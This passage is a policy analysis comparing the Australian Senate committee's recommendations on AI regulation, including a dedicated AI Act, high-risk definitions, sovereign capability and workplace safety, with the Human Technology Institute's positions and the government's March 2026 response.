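The 2024 prices are out of date because the chips and models that Australia would have to match have since advanced. The argument about dependence has become more prominent. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for the digital economy, warned in a speech that Australia could become a permanent "importer of intelligence". He said the country was strong in energy and data centres, but that most of the value lay in chips, models, software and intellectual property. *Australia's Plan to Turn Compute Into Sovereign AI* (Walker, 2026) is an August 2026 discussion with Charlton about how the government planned to use its computing capacity to move up to "sovereign AI".

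That is more ambitious than the 2025 joint report, in which HTI and e61 suggested that Australia's opportunity might lie in adopting AI well rather than in leading the world at building foundation models. Charlton co-founded e61 before entering Parliament but is no longer involved with it.

The Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE) wants the government to invest an additional A$5 billion in AI, including computing facilities, national datasets and specialised models. ATSE's *Artificial intelligence and data centres inquiry* (2026) estimates the extra benefit at A$25 billion to A$45 billion a year by 2034, based on the academy's own modelling with the consultancy Kearney. The estimate covers the whole package, so it doesn't show what a sovereign model alone would be worth.

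Others would rather secure better access to American AI. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* proposes that Australia negotiate access to the same capabilities that Americans have, with sensitive systems running in Australia. Australia could use its critical minerals and computing infrastructure to bargain. This is Davis's first option from 2024 with better terms. Australia would have more control over where a model ran, but an American company would still decide how to train it.

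## How far did the final report agree, and what did the government do?

The committee agreed with HTI on most of the main questions. It wanted common rules for high-risk AI across the economy, and it thought health and safety law could help protect workers from badly chosen software. Like Davis, it advised the government against trying to build an Australian rival to ChatGPT. The committee and HTI differed over how much a new Act should contain and how widely to define high-risk AI.

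HTI gave only some of these views to the senators. The others come from its research and from its submissions to the industry department and the Productivity Commission.

| Committee's recommendation | HTI's position | How close? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pass a dedicated AI Act for the whole economy (Option 3) | A short Act on top of existing law (2023); Option 2 or 3 (October 2024); a framework Act (2025) | Fairly close, but HTI wanted a thinner Act |
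| 2. Define high-risk AI by principles, plus a non-exhaustive list | Factors that a company weighs together, with independent review of doubtful cases (October 2024) | Close on principles |
| 3. Put general-purpose AI models on that list | A test based on a system's likely effects (October 2024) | Doubtful |
| 4. Increase support for sovereign AI capability where Australia has an advantage | No "moonshot"; ask independent experts first (Davis's written answer, June 2024) | Close on what to avoid |
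| 5. Count AI that affects rights at work as high-risk | Weigh effects on rights, health and finances (October 2024) | Partial |
| 6. Apply work health and safety law to AI | A similar duty on employers, as an idea to explore (May 2024) | Very close |
| 7. Consult workers and employers on further rules | Employers should involve workers in using and monitoring AI (Davis's testimony, May 2024) | Related, but a different kind of consultation |
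| 11 and 12. Give people a right to information about automated decisions, and create a legal framework for the government's own | People should be able to understand a decision and check that it was lawful (Santow's testimony, May 2024) | Close |

Recommendations 8 to 10 were about copyright, and Recommendation 13 was about AI infrastructure.

### Why the committee wanted a separate Act

The committee rejected Option 1, which would have added the guardrails to each sector's laws. It thought this would leave regulation "siloed" and make existing gaps worse, according to the Parliament of Australia.

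It saw merit in both Option 2 and Option 3, but preferred Option 3 partly because governments don't reform every area of law at once. If Parliament updated employment law first and left tenancy law for later, people applying for jobs would get the new protections while people applying to rent would have to wait, perhaps permanently if the government lost interest. A single Act could protect both groups from the same day.

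The committee said the government should try to minimise the "undesirable duplication" that an Act could create, but didn't suggest how. HTI suggested a way ten months later, when it proposed letting other statutes depart from the default rules.

The committee expected an Act to improve coordination, make regulation more efficient, and fit with what the EU, Canada, the UK and the US were doing or planning. The last argument is weak because, by the committee's own account, the four were taking different approaches, and Australia couldn't match them all. The EU's Act had commenced, Canada's bill was still before its parliament, Britain had announced that it would introduce a bill, and the US government was relying more on guidelines than on EU-style enforcement.

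The committee and HTI were closer than the label "Option 3" suggests, because both wanted a new Act as well as changes to older laws. The committee wanted Parliament to amend those laws where necessary, particularly on work and elections.

McGrath and Reynolds thought an AI Act should be a last resort, for gaps that Parliament couldn't fill by amending existing laws. Their position is close to HTI's four steps of 2023, except that HTI thought there were already enough gaps to justify a short Act. They said an Act would "invariably infringe on private sector productivity" and gave no estimate of the cost. They also called the government's inaction on AI a disgrace, though they made no alternative recommendations.

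Pocock (2024), in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, supported every recommendation but wanted the government to move faster on some. Parliament was entering its last sitting week of 2024, possibly the last before an election, and Pocock wanted a bill on mandatory guardrails in the next sitting period. The Greens also added recommendations, which the government later dealt with under headings such as data centres, workers, copyright and automated decisions. It placed none of them under AI safety and regulation, the heading it used to answer the call for an Act.

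### What should count as high-risk?

The government had asked whether to define high-risk AI by a list or by principles, and the committee recommended principles with a list of examples. The Law Council of Australia and the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body, had supported this combination in the government's consultation.

The two proposals would work well together, because if the supermarket bought a tool that wasn't on the list, HTI's independent authority could still review its assessment. McGrath and Reynolds thought the list was redundant because robust principles would already cover everything on it. They may be right, but a company could still save time and legal fees by finding its software on the list.

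The committee went further than HTI in Recommendation 3, which said the list of high-risk uses should explicitly include general-purpose AI models. This would make a language model high-risk whatever its use, whereas under HTI's factors it might count as high-risk when ranking CVs but not when drafting shopping lists.

A good argument for this is that the supermarket can't properly assess a model if the developer won't explain how it was trained. The committee cited the May 2024 edition of Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored models on 100 indicators. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 49, Google's Gemini 47 and Amazon's Titan 41. Overall, developers were most secretive about their training data.

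The committee's other reasons included complaints about the companies' market power, their use of copyrighted work and their avoidance of senators' questions. These complaints are fair but have less to do with risk, since a company can avoid senators' questions and still make a safe product.

The committee also argued that any firm with the resources to develop such models could afford to comply. That is probably true of Google and Meta, but the committee defined general-purpose AI very broadly. Its examples include AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play the video game StarCraft II. A small Australian developer could face the same duties as Google, even though the committee wanted to encourage an Australian AI industry.

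### Australian AI capability

In Recommendation 4, the committee said the government should continue to increase its support for sovereign AI capability, focusing on existing areas of advantage and on First Nations perspectives. The committee preferred smaller, specialised models and applications that run on other companies' models, and didn't want the government to back a general-purpose model.

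Davis had also advised against a moonshot, but wanted an independent study first. The committee recommended more support without asking for such a study. According to the Parliament of Australia, the committee agreed with the Productivity Commission "among other submitters". The commission had argued that general-purpose models need extreme quantities of data and investment, so Australia's comparative advantage lies elsewhere.

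That argument comes closer to ruling out an Australian model than Davis's evidence did. Monash University had proposed a middle course, in which Australia would push for an open model built by an international consortium of governments and public research bodies. The committee mentioned the proposal but made no recommendation on it.

### Workers' rights and consultation

The committee wanted the definition of high-risk AI to clearly include AI that affects people's rights at work. The government had already suggested in its proposals paper that several workplace uses could qualify, including CV scanners, systems that rate workers' performance and rostering systems that ignore caring duties. It thought a system that filled in payroll information from attendance records probably wouldn't qualify.

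The committee objected to the payroll example because pay mistakes can do serious harm. It warned against picking and choosing among workplace uses, and said employers have more bargaining power than workers and more information about how AI affects them. HTI's approach left more room for distinctions because its factors included the severity and likelihood of harm, as well as financial harm. The extra duties might therefore not apply to payroll software that rarely made mistakes.

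McGrath and Reynolds opposed Recommendation 5, saying that not every use of AI by "people at work" was high-risk. But the recommendation covers only AI that affects workers' rights, which would leave out a shop assistant who uses a chatbot to write a sign. Still, the committee's comments on payroll make it unclear which uses it would have counted as high-risk, so the senators had some reason to worry about red tape. A House of Representatives committee later also said that human resources uses of AI should count as high-risk, according to Information Age's *Using AI to hire workers is high risk*.

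HTI and the committee were closest on health and safety law. HTI's worker study had suggested exploring a duty on employers to take all reasonable steps to avoid harm from AI. The committee recommended extending the existing work health and safety framework to cover AI. That framework requires employers to identify and minimise risks and consult their staff, and it allows workers to stop work if there is a serious and imminent risk to safety.

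A retailer might then have to consult its staff before introducing a rostering app, and consider whether constantly checking their phones would exhaust them. The right to stop work would be less useful, since a bad roster is rarely an imminent danger.

The Parliament of Australia recorded broad support for this approach, including from AI companies and unions. Michael Gately, chief executive of the AI company Trellis Data, compared harmful AI to a defective car, which the manufacturer has to fix and pay compensation for. That comparison fits product liability better than workplace safety, where the retailer would still need to look for problems in its own shops even if the app worked exactly as its developer intended.

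McGrath and Reynolds supported Recommendation 6 as long as it applied only to legitimate risks to health and safety. They rejected the Victorian Trades Hall Council's description of keystroke and email monitoring as "dehumanising". But the council had also linked surveillance to overwork, stress and burnout. If the council was right about that link, McGrath and Reynolds' condition would exclude less monitoring from the recommendation than they seem to have intended.

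Under Recommendation 7, the government would consult workers and employers before making further rules about AI at work. Davis's complaint about invisible bystanders concerned employers who introduce software without involving their staff, which the recommendation doesn't address. McGrath and Reynolds could therefore support Recommendation 7 while insisting that the government shouldn't force private businesses to consult employees about how they use AI. The consultation Davis wanted would have to come mainly through Recommendation 6.

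### Did HTI influence the recommendations?

The committee cited HTI in 12 footnotes across the first five chapters of its final report. Nine refer to Davis's written answer, one to Davis's testimony and two to Santow's evidence. The count leaves out the sixth chapter, on the environment, and the interim report on elections.

None of the 12 footnotes is in the chapter that recommends an AI Act. The committee based its objections to Option 1 in that chapter on the proposals paper and on "many submitters to the consultation process". HTI may have been one of those submitters, since it responded to the consultation in October 2024, but the committee didn't name it.

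HTI may also have had some indirect influence through the government. Santow belonged to the temporary AI Expert Group, and the committee based its first two recommendations on the government's proposals paper. Pocock dates the end of the group's term to September 2024, the month the paper came out, although the government had planned to end it in June. If Santow's advice affected the paper, it also affected those recommendations. The committee's account of the group doesn't cover what individual members advised, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

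There is more direct evidence that the institute influenced the report's findings on workers. The committee quoted Davis at length, and later in the same chapter found that consultation was "presently insufficient". Davis had made that criticism, so the testimony probably helped. But the committee then said that a national framework for "transparency, consultation and negotiation" was missing. Joseph Mitchell of the ACTU had used those words at a hearing, which suggests that the unions had at least as much influence on this finding.

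Santow's evidence on automated decisions may have had a clearer effect. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, Santow said that people should be able to understand the reasoning behind a decision and tell whether it complied with technical and legal requirements. The committee made both points in similar language in its conclusions. But it had paraphrased Santow's testimony, so some of the resemblance may come from the committee's own wording.

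Santow also wanted to give regulators the tools to apply existing laws to AI. The committee presented this as an alternative to a dedicated AI regulator. HTI's 2023 plan had combined stronger existing regulators with an AI Commissioner to advise them, so the two approaches were less opposed than they appeared. The committee recommended neither, although it supported a body to monitor the government's own automated decisions.

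### The government's response

The Australian Government responded in March 2026, sixteen months after the final report. It grouped the recommendations by theme and didn't say which ones it accepted.

In response to Recommendation 1, the government said it would build on existing laws, including those on privacy, consumer protection, discrimination and workplace safety. It had released a National AI Plan on 2 December 2025, which aims to capture the economic opportunity, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. The government's summary of the plan mentions neither a dedicated AI Act nor mandatory guardrails.

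The government did not go even as far as Option 1, under which Parliament would have written the guardrails into existing laws. Instead, it promised to keep reviewing those laws and to consider further action as new risks emerged.

The government didn't follow Recommendation 2, to define high-risk AI, or Recommendation 3, to classify general-purpose models as high-risk. It pointed to the new Australian AI Safety Institute, which would receive A$29.8 million over four years to test advanced models and advise ministers and regulators. Pocock had asked for a body like this. The institute would also do some of the work HTI had planned for an AI Commissioner, though the government didn't describe it as an independent statutory office. It will not be a regulator, so companies' legal duties will still depend on other laws.

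The government responded more fully to Recommendation 4. Much like the committee, it saw Australia's advantage in specialised applications for industries such as healthcare, agriculture and advanced manufacturing. It announced a new funding round for partnerships between businesses and researchers, and listed existing support, including A$1 billion for AI and other critical technologies through the National Reconstruction Fund. It didn't commit to building a national foundation model.

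In response to Recommendation 5, the government did not promise to treat AI that affects workers' rights as high-risk. It cited an estimate by Jobs and Skills Australia that only 4% of the workforce was in occupations with high exposure to automation, and that the largest effects on employment were at least a decade away. That analysis was based on the capabilities of GPT-4, a 2023 model that newer systems had far surpassed by the time the government responded. It also did not measure the harm from unfair rosters or performance scores.

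The government left Recommendation 6 to a review of the model work health and safety laws by Safe Work Australia, the national policy body. The review was considering AI, and ministers would decide what to do with any recommendations it made. Recommendation 7 came closest to acceptance. The government promised to continue discussions with businesses, unions and experts, and said consultation between employers and employees could help both benefit from AI, but it announced no new duty on employers to consult.

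The government was developing a legal framework for its own automated decisions in response to the Robodebt royal commission, as Recommendation 12 had urged. The framework would be technology-neutral, an approach HTI generally preferred.

From 10 December 2026, a change to the Privacy Act will require organisations covered by the Act to explain in their privacy policies what kinds of substantially automated decisions they make that affect people's rights or interests, and what personal information they use to make them. Someone rejected for a supermarket job may then be able to find out that the company uses software to rank CVs.

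Recommendation 11 would also have let that applicant ask how the software reached its decision. The government had agreed to such a right in September 2023, but by March 2026 it said only that it was considering the proposal as part of its work on automated decisions in government services. A right limited to those services would not help an applicant turned down by a supermarket.
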